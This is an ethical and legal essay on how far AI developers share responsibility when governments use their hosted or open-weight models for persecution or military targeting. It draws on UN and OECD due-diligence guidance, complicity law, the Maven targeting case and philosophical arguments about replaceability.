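The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. But the test cannot help a prosecutor who has to prove purpose. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI and criminal liability, explains that American law usually requires purpose for aiding and abetting, and compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution ads to disguise them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and capped the number of alerts they sent to a child protection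 centre. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite warnings from regulators and Congress, but it treated those pharmacies like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

The guide concludes that an AI company will rarely be an accomplice merely because it knew of misuse, even after warnings. There is some risk, according to the guide, that prosecutors would charge a developer directly with recklessly causing harm, but probably only if it had received repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm and then decided against feasible and widely recognised safeguards. The guide still advises companies to monitor for misuse and respond to warnings promptly, so a lawyer who tells a developer to avoid finding out about misuse is giving poor advice.

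The advice would be even worse under the international tribunals' knowledge standard. Someone who believes a fact is highly probable meets the first half of the *Global-Tech* test and is already aware of the "substantial likelihood" that was enough in Charles Taylor's case, even if they did nothing to avoid confirming the fact, such as deleting a report.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

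The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, state that companies should "know and show" that they respect human rights. The Principles apply to every company, whatever its national law requires, though they are not a treaty. What a company should do depends on how it is involved in a harm.

| Involvement | An example for the developer | What the Principles expect |
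|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own systems leak believers' letters | Stop the harm and remedy it |
| Contributing | It builds a matching system for the detention unit | Stop contributing, help with the remedy, and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm |
| Directly linked | A contractor puts the model into software that the detention unit buys, which the developer had no reason to expect | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails |

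A company only linked to a harm does not have to remedy it, as Debevoise and Enodo (2017) point out in a comparison of the three categories. Under the Principles, it may also consider how much influence it has, how severe the abuse is, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and whether ending it would harm people.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied these categories to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. In one of its examples, a company sells software that monitors workers' emails and flags bad moods and complaints about management. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for union busting, uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, its design lacked safeguards, and the customer's record made the harm more likely. The seller does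 not contribute if a university obtains the same software for research but secretly uses it on its own staff, because the seller could not have foreseen this.

The developer selling to the ministry falls between these cases. The ministry's record is at least as bad as the union buster's, but the intended use of a translation model is harmless. The example therefore does not settle whether an ordinary subscription contributes to the detentions, but it suggests that the developer cannot judge the sale by the product alone.

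### From linked to contributing

A company can move from one category to another without changing its product. In another OECD example, a firm buys labelled images for detecting skin cancer from a supplier whose workers say that the graphic pictures damage their mental health. The firm is directly linked to the harm, and if it keeps buying and does nothing about the problem, it may become a contributor. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, had given similar advice about banks in 2017. BankTrack, the campaign group that requested it, quotes the advice's warning about a bank that "over time fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent or mitigate the harm.

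Suppose the developer learns in January that a contractor's software, which relies on the developer's model, has reached the detention unit. The developer is now linked to the arrests. It could write to the contractor, threaten to withdraw access, or have the model refuse that kind of request. If it does none of these and renews the contractor's account in December, it has become a contributor to them.

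A developer that runs the service has knowingly kept supplying the model's help all year, which supports the reclassification even though the model helps with no more arrests in December than in January. The reclassification is much harder to justify for a company that sold a finished copy, provides no updates and has no influence over the buyer. Its inaction added nothing, and the OECD says that a contribution must be substantial.

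"Over time" also needs a limit. Ruggie (2016), who drafted the Principles, wrote that ending a relationship must be an option, particularly for severe abuses "where no progress is evident in reasonable time". A year may be reasonable for improving conditions at a data-labelling firm, but it is far too long when people are going to prison every month.

### What a company should have known

In 2008 a panel of legal experts convened by the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, proposed a broader test in *Corporate Complicity and Legal Accountability*. Under this test, a company should expect legal risk if it meets three conditions. Its conduct must enable a gross abuse, make it worse or make it easier to commit. The company must have wanted to help, known that its conduct was likely to contribute, or been in a position where it "should have known"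 this. It must also be close to the abuser or the victims, either geographically or through the length, frequency and nature of its dealings with them.

The "should have known" standard covers negligent developers, whom the *Global-Tech* test does not. What a company should have known depends on what a reasonable company in its position would have found out. A developer with a sales office near the ministry and a team that reads the local press has little excuse for not knowing about the prisons, but a two-person firm on another continent might have an excuse. The panel drew on civil as well as criminal law and wanted to show prudent companies where danger begins, so a company that fails its test has not necessarily committed a crime.

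B-Tech, a project on technology companies run by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), applied the Guiding Principles to customers' conduct in two companion papers. *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) treats how people use a product as part of what its maker must assess. In *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), B-Tech expects companies to scrutinise their own business practices and influence their business partners.

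General-purpose models make this harder, because knowledge and skill are often in different companies. BSR observes that the businesses closest to a use can often identify its risks best but may lack the money or expertise to deal with them. The ministry's contractor may know exactly what the detention unit does, while only the developer knows how to train the model to refuse, and if they don't talk to each other, each can blame the other for the problem.

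The OECD published its guidance on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance suggests that companies set criteria for flagging high-risk sales and investigate those sales before approving them, without holding up the rest. It also suggests that they train staff to spot dangerous customers, consider human rights when they reward sales teams, and give resellers a way to report risks. A salesperson who earns a commission on the ministry's contract has a financial reason not to ask about prisons, so the advice about rewards may matter more than it seems.

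All this remains a recommendation, and some campaigners think it is too weak. OECD Watch's *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes the final text for not identifying the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment, though it still calls the guidance useful. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, objects that the guidance uses only a single box to address states that use AI against dissidents and ethnic minorities. The guidance tells companies to consider staying out of, or leaving, places where they cannot respect human rights, but it does not say how bad conditions must be before they do so.

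### When the developer cannot look

Many developers promise business customers not to read their data. The promise protects patients, lawyers' clients and trade secrets, and a developer should not break it on a hunch. But the developer can still examine invoices, support requests, sales emails and usage figures. Microsoft's reviewers found enough in records like these for the company to act against Unit 8200 without opening the unit's files.

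Some developers also offer "zero data retention", which means they do not store a customer's requests after answering them, so nobody can later read last month's letters. An automatic filter can still check each request as the model processes it, and the developer can keep a count of alerts without keeping the text. Deleting data is a sensible policy if the developer offers it to hospitals and banks on the same terms, but it looks suspicious if the developer first suggests it to the ministry after a run of alerts.

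Classified networks are the hardest obstacle, since there, as with Claude Gov, the developer may have neither the requests nor a count of alerts.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American war with Iran, though not a case of persecution, shows how little a developer may know about a very important use of its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built for the US military. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

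On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Elese's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* noted early on that the UN had not confirmed the death toll, and cited a New York Times report that outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken American strike. Investigators concluded that the weapon was probably a US-made Tomahawk. As of 10 June, the Pentagon was investigating the strike but had not publicly accepted responsibility.

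It is not known whether Claude played any part in choosing the school. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a stronger title than its text supports, since according to the entry it is uncertain how the military used the model.

Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know "exactly how these models were used". He also said the use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how Claude was used. One could defend Amodei by saying he meant the general procedure. A manufacturer that has never seen a particular prescription can still know that the hospital requires a doctor to sign each one. But then Amodei would be relying on the customer's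 rules without knowing whether anyone followed them in this case.

The rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, is also weak evidence of how carefully people checked the targets. Many officers may have worked in parallel, and some targets may have been on file for years, so we can't infer from the rate how long anyone spent on the school. Still, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude could dilute human judgment.

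On the public facts, this does not look like wilful blindness. Nothing suggests that Anthropic believed the military was likely to hit a school, or that it sought secrecy to avoid finding out. Secrecy is normal for a military customer. The fairer criticism concerns what a developer should ask before it supplies a targeting platform, such as how old the intelligence behind a target may be, how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions and who investigates mistakes. A military could answer these questions in general terms without revealing any targets.

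### Agreeing in advance not to see

If the ministry wants the model on a closed network, the developer will know before signing that it will never see a letter or a name. It might later say truthfully that it did not know what the detention unit was doing.

The philosopher Holly Smith discussed this kind of excuse in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor injures a premature baby with a treatment because he hasn't read a recent journal article showing that it is dangerous. Smith calls his failure to read the article a "benighting act", and asks whether he is to blame for the injury or only for that failure. Either way, his ignorance doesn't clear him of blame. If it is wrong for the developer to sign the contract, then signing is the developer's benighting act.

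Choosing not to know what a customer does is not always wrong. Banks rent out safe deposit boxes without looking inside, and nobody calls them accomplices whenever a thief rents one. They have good reasons to offer everyone the same privacy and no special grounds to suspect most customers. But a bank would deserve blame if it switched off the vault camera at a known jewel thief's request. Similarly, a developer may reasonably accept secrecy from a defence ministry with a decent record. But if it already thinks the security ministry will very likely use the model to find religious believers, and it prefers a closed network because nobody could then prove that it knew, it is wilfully blind from the day it signs the contract.

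The harder case is a developer that puts the probability of misuse at 30 per cent and accepts the closed network only because the ministry insists. That developer is reckless, not wilfully blind. Accepting this risk is also worse than accepting the same risk on a service the developer runs, where it could discover its mistake and stop. A developer that won't be able to detect misuse after deployment therefore needs to find out more about the customer before it agrees.

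Some arrangements can restore part of the oversight the developer loses. The ministry could let an independent inspector with a security clearance examine the logs, limit the software to named offices, or accept a licence that is renewed every six months only if the inspector is satisfied. A written promise not to persecute anybody is worth much less, because a ministry that jails people without trial will readily sign one. If the ministry rejects every serious check, the developer should decline to supply it.

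### How much checking is proportionate?

The Guiding Principles accept that no company can investigate everyone, and tell companies with very many customers to begin where the risk of severe harm is greatest. The invented figures below show why, by comparing the average cost of finding one persecutor. This is the cost of one check divided by the chance that the customer is using the model for persecution, assuming that a check always detects a persecutor.

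| Customer | Chance of use for persecution | Cost of one check | Cost per persecutor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer | 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 | $5,000,000 |
| An ordinary company | 1 in 10,000 | $200 | $2,000,000 |
| A company that a quick screen has flagged | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| The security ministry | 3 in 10 | $50,000 | About $167,000 |

The most expensive check is the best value, even ignoring that a ministry can imprison far more people than a single user can. Checking every consumer would also invade the privacy of millions of innocent people.

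For a consumer, automatic filters and a review of serious alerts are normally enough. The developer doesn't need to ask where someone works or why they want a letter translated. It should still act on specific warnings, including those from outside the company, and use what it has learned from earlier cases like those in OpenAI's threat reports.

A company should tell the developer who it is and roughly what it is building. That is enough for a bakery that wants help with its accounts. A firm that sells record-matching software to police forces should also say which forces it supplies, what records the software will search and whether it resells access. The developer can check the answers against the firm's website and public contracts, and require the firm to report any new government customer before connecting that customer.

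A developer should investigate a security ministry before selling it a model. It should find out which offices will use the model, which databases they will connect to it and what the law lets them arrest people for. It should not rely only on officials' answers. The Guiding Principles recommend consulting the people a project may affect or, if that is impossible, independent experts and human rights defenders. Interviewing believers inside the country could get them arrested, so the developer should begin with exiles, lawyers and researchers abroad. It should repeat the investigation when the law changes, when the ministry asks for a new feature, and before each renewal.

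If the ministry lies convincingly, a developer that asked good questions and had no way of discovering the truth is not to blame for believing it. The ministry may instead refuse to say whether the detention unit will have access. It could have an innocent reason, such as a general rule against discussing its internal organisation. But the developer has then asked the most important question about the sale and received no answer, and if it signs anyway, it can no longer say it never considered that the unit might have access.

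## Does releasing a model's weights reduce responsibility for later use?

A developer that publishes its model's weights has no customer to question. An official at the ministry can download the model and use it on the believers' letters without the developer knowing. The developer also cannot update the safeguards on that copy or revoke access to it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people download OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot reverse its release.

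### Nobody to refuse

The developer can argue that this makes the arrests remote. It doesn't know that the ministry has the model, and it doesn't decide who gets each copy. Other people may also have changed the model before the ministry got it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A contractor could build the detention unit's software on a version that a student had adapted for translating poetry. The original developer would then know less than a firm that sold the ministry a copy in good faith, because that firm would at least know who its customer was.

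Even specific knowledge about the ministry would be harder to act on. If the ministry published a tender for detention software built on the developer's next open model, the developer would know who planned to use the model and why, but it could not keep the model from the ministry without keeping it from everybody. Similarly, few people would call a mapmaker an accomplice for publishing an atlas after learning that the secret police will buy it. The tender is still a reason to reconsider what the release contains. If the main improvement is in reading the minority's language, the developer could offer that version only as a hosted service.

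### The choice to give up control

On the opposing view, the developer is responsible for not knowing how its model is used, because it could have hosted the model instead. It may have to answer for that earlier choice, like the doctor in Holly Smith's example who harms a patient because he has not read a medical journal.

This argument supports a stricter standard before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends that developers set more cautious risk thresholds for open models, because most protections that depend on controlling deployment disappear after release. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models.

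Some invented figures show why the standard should differ. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the ministry will use the model to find 20 believers a month. If the developer hosts the model and would discover and stop this after three months, the expected number of believers found is 0.3 × 20 × 3 = 18. If it releases the weights and the copy stays useful for two years, the expected number is 0.3 × 20 × 24 = 144. The expected harm is eight times as great, so a probability of misuse that is reasonable for a hosted service may be too high for a release.

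The comparison with the drunk driver goes too far. Publishing a model helps researchers, hospitals and small companies, whereas drink-driving has no worthwhile purpose. The drunk driver also causes the crash himself, while the ministry's officers, not the developer, make the arrests. A developer that ignored the risk deserves blame for a careless release, but this does not make it complicit in every arrest that follows. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes more strictly that a developer must not release a model it cannot release safely. That may be right for a model that could help design a biological weapon, but for the tasks the ministry wants done, it would rule out every open model that can translate.

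A release comes much closer to complicity if the developer uses it to escape responsibility. Suppose the developer has been hosting the model for the ministry, finds out about the detention unit and closes the account. A week later it publishes the same weights and emails the ministry a link. It knows who will use the weights and for what, so it has in effect delivered the model to the detention unit, even though everyone else can download it too.

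Developers also keep making choices after a release. Most publish new versions, and each is a new decision, made with what they have learned since the last one. If an engineer from the detention unit complains on a public forum that the model misreads believers' surnames, and the developer's staff knowingly fix this for the unit, they are helping an identified recipient, just as they would be under a support contract.

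### Image models and German criminal law

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when the people responsible for an image model could be criminally liable in Germany if a user makes child sexual abuse material with it. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars started with a general-purpose model that anyone can download, then considered how changing its features would affect liability. The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding, but only if they acted intentionally, which can include recognising a risk and accepting it.

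For the provider, releasing a model differs from hosting it mainly in when the safeguards have to be good enough. A released model's safeguards must be good enough when the user downloads it, while a hosted model's must be good enough at every request, because the provider can keep updating the model. A host may also learn what users are making, which can oblige it to act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still advise providers to host, because a host can respond to what it learns.

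The rule for downloads applies to the safeguards as they stand on the day of the download, which makes it stricter than a rule based on the day of publication. Safeguards that were strong when the developer posted a file may be badly out of date when somebody downloads it three years later. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, but it can take the file off its own page.

A model's general purpose does not create or remove liability. If a model is intended partly for making abuse images, as some add-ons circulating on the darknet are, its developer clearly intends to support the crime. When a third party modifies a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further from the user. The original developer could still be liable, though this is harder to establish.

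All this is a prediction about what courts might do, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues know of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. They note that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the internet provider's service to access abuse material. A higher court later overturned the ruling. Their account of intent also seems harsher than the Federal Court of Justice's rule on everyday services, under which providing a service while merely thinking it might be used for a crime normally doesn't count as aiding.

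The points about purpose and modification apply well to persecution, since a contractor that retrains an open model to pick out believers' letters has built a tool for persecution and is also the last to modify the model. The test of safeguards is harder to apply, because a translated sermon is the same text whether a preacher or a jailer asks for it. Abuse images are illegal whoever asks for them, so a developer can try to build a model that will not produce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from training data is a relatively robust way to prevent misuse of open models, but removing the minority's language would mainly deprive the minority of a translator.

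### Armies and police forces that use open models

In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Meta's Llama. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, later found that the Chinese military had sought tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in dozens of procurement documents over six months. Private companies won most of the contracts. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one notice for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and be capable of "intelligent attack". Taipei Times (2025) reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco has unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek.

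An army's use of a model is not persecution, but police use can come closer to it. Cheung and Lau describe Chinese police trials in which DeepSeek analyses faces and crowds on video or combines case data. Most police use is still for simpler tasks, such as drafting documents, which the ministry also wants done.

A closer parallel is the tool for monitoring protests on social media that OpenAI exposed in February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that the model listed most often in the tool's code for the analysis was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. OpenAI discovered this only because the operators also used ChatGPT. Meta did not confirm that its model was involved, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*. If the tool ran only on the operators' own machines, Meta would have had no way to check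 whether its model was involved.

Open models may also contribute less to the surveillance of minorities than one might expect. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor them effectively. The Chinese state is therefore funding its own models, including at a laboratory in Beijing whose research priorities include monitoring public opinion in these languages. A critic who blames the developer of an open model for this surveillance would have to show that the authorities built on that model.

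Hosting a model does not give its developer complete control either. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports on a Reuters review, published in July 2026, of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Some researchers used distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that classifies text for social media monitoring. They did this even though Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Still, distillation copies only selected abilities, and a developer that detects it can stop supplying answers, whereas an open release hands over the whole model at once.

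From these reports, the developer of a new open model can foresee that some people will probably use it in similar ways, but can't predict particular cases. That is still a good reason to consider such uses before publishing the model.

### Licences that nobody can enforce

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain why the licence terms on open models may be unenforceable. Copyright can bind people who never dealt with the owner, but Henderson and Lemley think it largely doesn't cover model weights. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and open licences encourage people to pass the model on. If the ministry gets its copy from someone who reposted the model without the restrictions, it has no contract with the developer. Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to enforce bans on harmful uses than bans on building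 competing products. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce either kind.

In Klyman's sample, developers of open models prohibited an average of 24.5 kinds of use, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Klyman suggests this may be partly because unenforceable bans place less of a burden on developers. Only seven of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited surveillance-related content. Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies banned content "undermining the state's religious policy". The ministry could easily accept such a term, but a believer who translated a banned sermon might violate it.

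Forbidding a use does little to clear the developer of responsibility for it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that a ban on abuse material gives a provider no immunity, and that prosecutors could use the ban as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The ban is certainly evidence of foresight, but it is weaker evidence of acceptance, since people don't usually forbid what they accept. That defence is weaker for a developer that never meant to enforce the ban. A ban may still do some good if it leads a cautious contractor to turn down the detention unit's work.

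### Believers can download the model too

A believer with a suitable laptop can use an open model to translate a letter offline, whereas a hosted service may keep records that the ministry could demand or steal. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights newsletter* recommends open models to dissidents for this reason, including recent ones from Meta and NVIDIA that run on personal computers. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make it easier to adapt a model to languages that companies neglect, which may well include the minority's.

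The ministry may benefit more from the most capable models because it can afford the hardware. HRF notes that Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, needs expensive equipment, so most activists would have to trust a company to run it for them. HRF also warns that the model can reproduce Chinese state censorship. This problem can remain after developers adapt a model. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a finding that a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen softened criticism of Uganda's government.

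Helping some believers can partly justify the release, although it does not cancel a contribution to the imprisonment of others. It is a much better reason than shorter passport queues, because some of the benefit goes to the group that bears the risk. The benefit and the harm can be hard to separate. If the developer trains its open model to read the minority's language well, it gives believers a private translator and saves the ministry the expense of building its own. The developer should first ask members of the minority whether they want this. They may disagree with each other, since an exile who needs to write home safely has much to gain and a preacher whose letters the police have already seized may have more to lose.

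## Does it matter that another supplier would step in?

A developer that hosts its model can argue that refusing the ministry's contract would save nobody, because the ministry would use an equally good downloadable model and find the same believers just as soon. The developer concludes that accepting the contract is not wrong. Most of this replaceability defence is a prediction about the ministry, but the last step relies on the moral claim that an act cannot be wrong if things would have turned out the same without it.

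### If only consequences matter

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined excuses of this kind in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He noticed that most people do not take them very seriously, but that they are hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), he accepted that a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons does no wrong if taking it really makes no difference. But he thought people often say their acts make no difference when they do.

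People often judge a benefit by how much it reduces the whole problem, a mistake Glover called a size illusion. A donation that saves one person from starving barely reduces a famine, but it makes all the difference to that person. If the developer's refusal would keep six people out of a prison system that holds thousands, calling the effect negligible would be the same mistake.

People also overlook harm that is spread thinly. Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 baked beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead of stealing a whole plate. Nobody would miss a single bean, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, equal to one person's lunch. A cloud host, a developer and a contractor who each call their share of the detentions trivial are in the bandits' position.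 But this argument doesn't answer a developer whose rival would eagerly step in, because the village would have lost just as many beans if one bandit had stayed at home and another had taken his place.

Glover also counted indirect effects. A political party that seems certain to lose sheds supporters, so a vote for it can help slow its decline even if it can't change the result. Similarly, a developer that publicly refuses the ministry might lead a competitor's engineers to ask why their own company accepted. This could matter a great deal if only two or three companies had a suitable model. It matters much less once somebody has published a capable open model, because the ministry then doesn't need any company's consent.

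### George the chemist

In 1973 Bernard Williams used a similar scientist, George, to attack this way of thinking. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. In the version in God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, the colleague isn't keen on the research either, but points out that it will go on without George. Williams added that the job would otherwise go to somebody with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

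According to FIU's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, have to tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably advance more slowly. Williams objected that this treats George's opposition to chemical warfare as one more item in the sum, to be set aside whenever other people's plans mean that acting on it would lower total welfare. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a person who must always adjust to what others would do loses their integrity.

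Integrity is harder to attribute to a company, since a company has no conscience and may replace its managers every few years. But its engineers have consciences, and an engineer who refuses to tune the matching software has the same reason as George, even if a colleague will do it instead. A company can also make public commitments that its staff and customers rely on. A ban on using its products for religious persecution is hardly a commitment if the company drops it whenever a rival has no such ban.

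An obvious objection is that George protects his own integrity while other people suffer for it. Williams did not think integrity should always take priority. In another of his cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visiting traveller shoots one, and Williams thought the traveller probably should. One difference from George's case is that the captives beg the traveller to do it. A developer that claims to be supplying the ministry for the believers' own good should find out whether any of them, perhaps in exile, would ask it to.

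### How quickly could the ministry replace the model?

The defence's factual claim, that another supplier would step in, is stronger for AI than for most products. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model on a general index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that a publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated an average gap of four months in the first part of the year. The gap depends on the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills.

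A few months' lag is unlikely to matter for translating letters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours, and a human translator needs much less than that for a letter. However, these are general measures and may be a poor guide to performance in the minority's language. DeepSeek's trouble with Uyghur and Tibetan shows that a strong model can still be a poor substitute. It also matters whether a substitute was available at the time, and the judges in the Cisco case gave weight to China's inability to build such a system alone back then.

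Even with an equal model available, the ministry would have to connect it to its records and retrain its staff. The Pentagon's move away from Claude gives some idea of how long this takes a large government customer. The Pentagon ordered the removal in March 2026. In September Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the work on the Maven targeting platform had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his praise for the replacements is weaker evidence than the dates.

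The South Korean site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products only in early October, missing an end-of-August target because it had built Claude into several systems. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work.

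The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it switched suppliers, so its experience doesn't show what happens to a customer that loses its model overnight. It also had several of the world's best AI companies competing to replace Anthropic, and a ministry under sanctions might not. But a ministry that jails people without trial may skip months of security testing, and Unit 8200 reportedly had another cloud in mind soon after Microsoft cut it off. The ministry would therefore likely find a replacement, but the new model would probably take weeks or months to work as well as the old one.

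### What a delay is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer's model would help the detention unit find 20 believers a month, or 480 over a two-year contract. Without any model, the unit's clerks find 8 a month. If the developer refuses, the ministry has a 90 per cent chance of getting a replacement working after four months and a 10 per cent chance of finding none within the two years. The replacement is weaker in the minority's language, and with it the unit would find 18 believers a month.

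With a replacement, the unit finds 4 × 8 + 20 × 18 = 392 believers. Without one, it finds 24 × 8 = 192. The expected number after a refusal is therefore

0.9 × 392 + 0.1 × 192 = 372

which is 108 fewer than if the developer had signed. Most of the benefit comes from cases in which another supplier does step in. When that happens, refusal still spares 88 people, 48 because of the delay and 40 because the substitute is worse. So "somebody else will do it" can be true nine times out of ten and still be a poor reason to sign.

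The result changes a great deal with the assumptions about the replacement.

| What follows a refusal | Believers found in two years | Compared with signing |
|---|---|---|
| An equal model, at once | 480 | No difference |
| An equal model, after half a month | 474 | 6 fewer |
| A probable replacement, slower and weaker | 372 | 108 fewer |
| A rival's custom tool after one month, finding 24 a month | 560 | 80 more |

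Only the first row fits the replaceability defence exactly. The second row is perhaps closest to the case of a ministry with good programmers and a suitable open model, and Glover's size illusion would lead us to overlook its six people. Some of the people spared may only gain time, since the unit could reach their letters later. But a few more months of freedom are valuable in themselves, and a family can use them to leave the country.

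The last row is a case like George's, where a more zealous competitor would take the job. If refusing would really bring in a company that builds whatever the detention unit asks for, signing would have better consequences, and even Margalit would allow a rotten compromise that prevented much worse cruelty. A developer should be slow to believe this about its own case, because the belief would justify taking a contract it stands to profit from. It also needs a reason to think the ministry would settle for the milder tool for two years when it could have the rival's.

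### Staying in order to moderate

Companies sometimes argue that by staying they can improve a government's conduct, or at least treat people better than their replacements would. American firms tested a version of this argument in South Africa under apartheid. In March 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors who had at first wanted the company to leave the country, published six principles for American employers there. According to Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles*, they called on companies to desegregate eating and work facilities, employ people fairly, pay them equally, train black workers, promote them, and improve their lives outside work. According to Multinational Monitor, the signatories agreed in December 1984 to lobby the government against apartheid as well.

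Supporters of staying in South Africa had a serious worry that workers would suffer if firms left. Huber (1984), in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, argued that heavier demands could drive out the most progressive employers and hurt the workers the code was meant to help. Black workers who lost jobs with equal pay might well have shared this worry.

Bernasek and Porter (1997), in *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa*, examined wages, promotion into supervisory and management jobs, and the growth of nonwhite employment at a sample of American signatories. They found the code's impact "modest at best". Their evidence concerns workplaces, so it can't settle whether the companies' presence or lobbying influenced the government.

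Seidman (2003), in *Monitoring Multinationals*, traced the history of the scheme and found much of its monitoring weak. Arthur D. Little, the firm that graded the companies, did no research of its own, relied largely on figures from company managers, and never asked unions or workers for their views. The companies signed up because universities, pension funds and cities were threatening to sell their shares, not out of conscience. By 1985, 112 of the about 250 American companies in South Africa had signed the code. Even in its stronger form, the code did not stop the companies from selling strategic goods and services to the South African military.

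The workers got more out of the code than these findings suggest. In *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*, Webb (2023) used archives and interviews with former workers and trade unionists, and examined disputes at Ford, Borg Warner and Colgate-Palmolive. She concludes that the code did little to threaten the most violent and entrenched forms of apartheid, but that workers used its promises as leverage against their employers. The government was reforming its labour law and admitting black workers to recognised unions at the same time, so the effects of the code and the reforms are hard to separate, and interviews held decades later depend on memory. No study of this kind can show what would have happened if the companies had left in 1977.

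The most useful comparison for the developer is a company that directly supplied apartheid's controls. Seidman recounts that two Polaroid employees discovered in 1970 that the company's film was being used in the passes that restricted black South Africans' movements. Their campaign forced Polaroid to block its sales in South Africa, whereas equal pay at the company would have done nothing about the passes. Likewise, a developer that desegregates its local office or funds a school for the minority is doing something decent, but this does not affect its model's use in reading letters for the detention unit.

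The South African record therefore weakly supports keeping the passport office as a customer while pressing the ministry to change. It doesn't support continuing to help the detention unit. Seidman's account also suggests that influence depends on outside pressure, including a believable threat to leave. This creates a problem for a developer that claims both that it is replaceable and that it can influence the ministry by staying. If the ministry could replace the developer next week without losing anything, it has no reason to change to keep it. If it would make concessions to keep the developer, then losing the model would hurt it, and a refusal would probably have made a difference.

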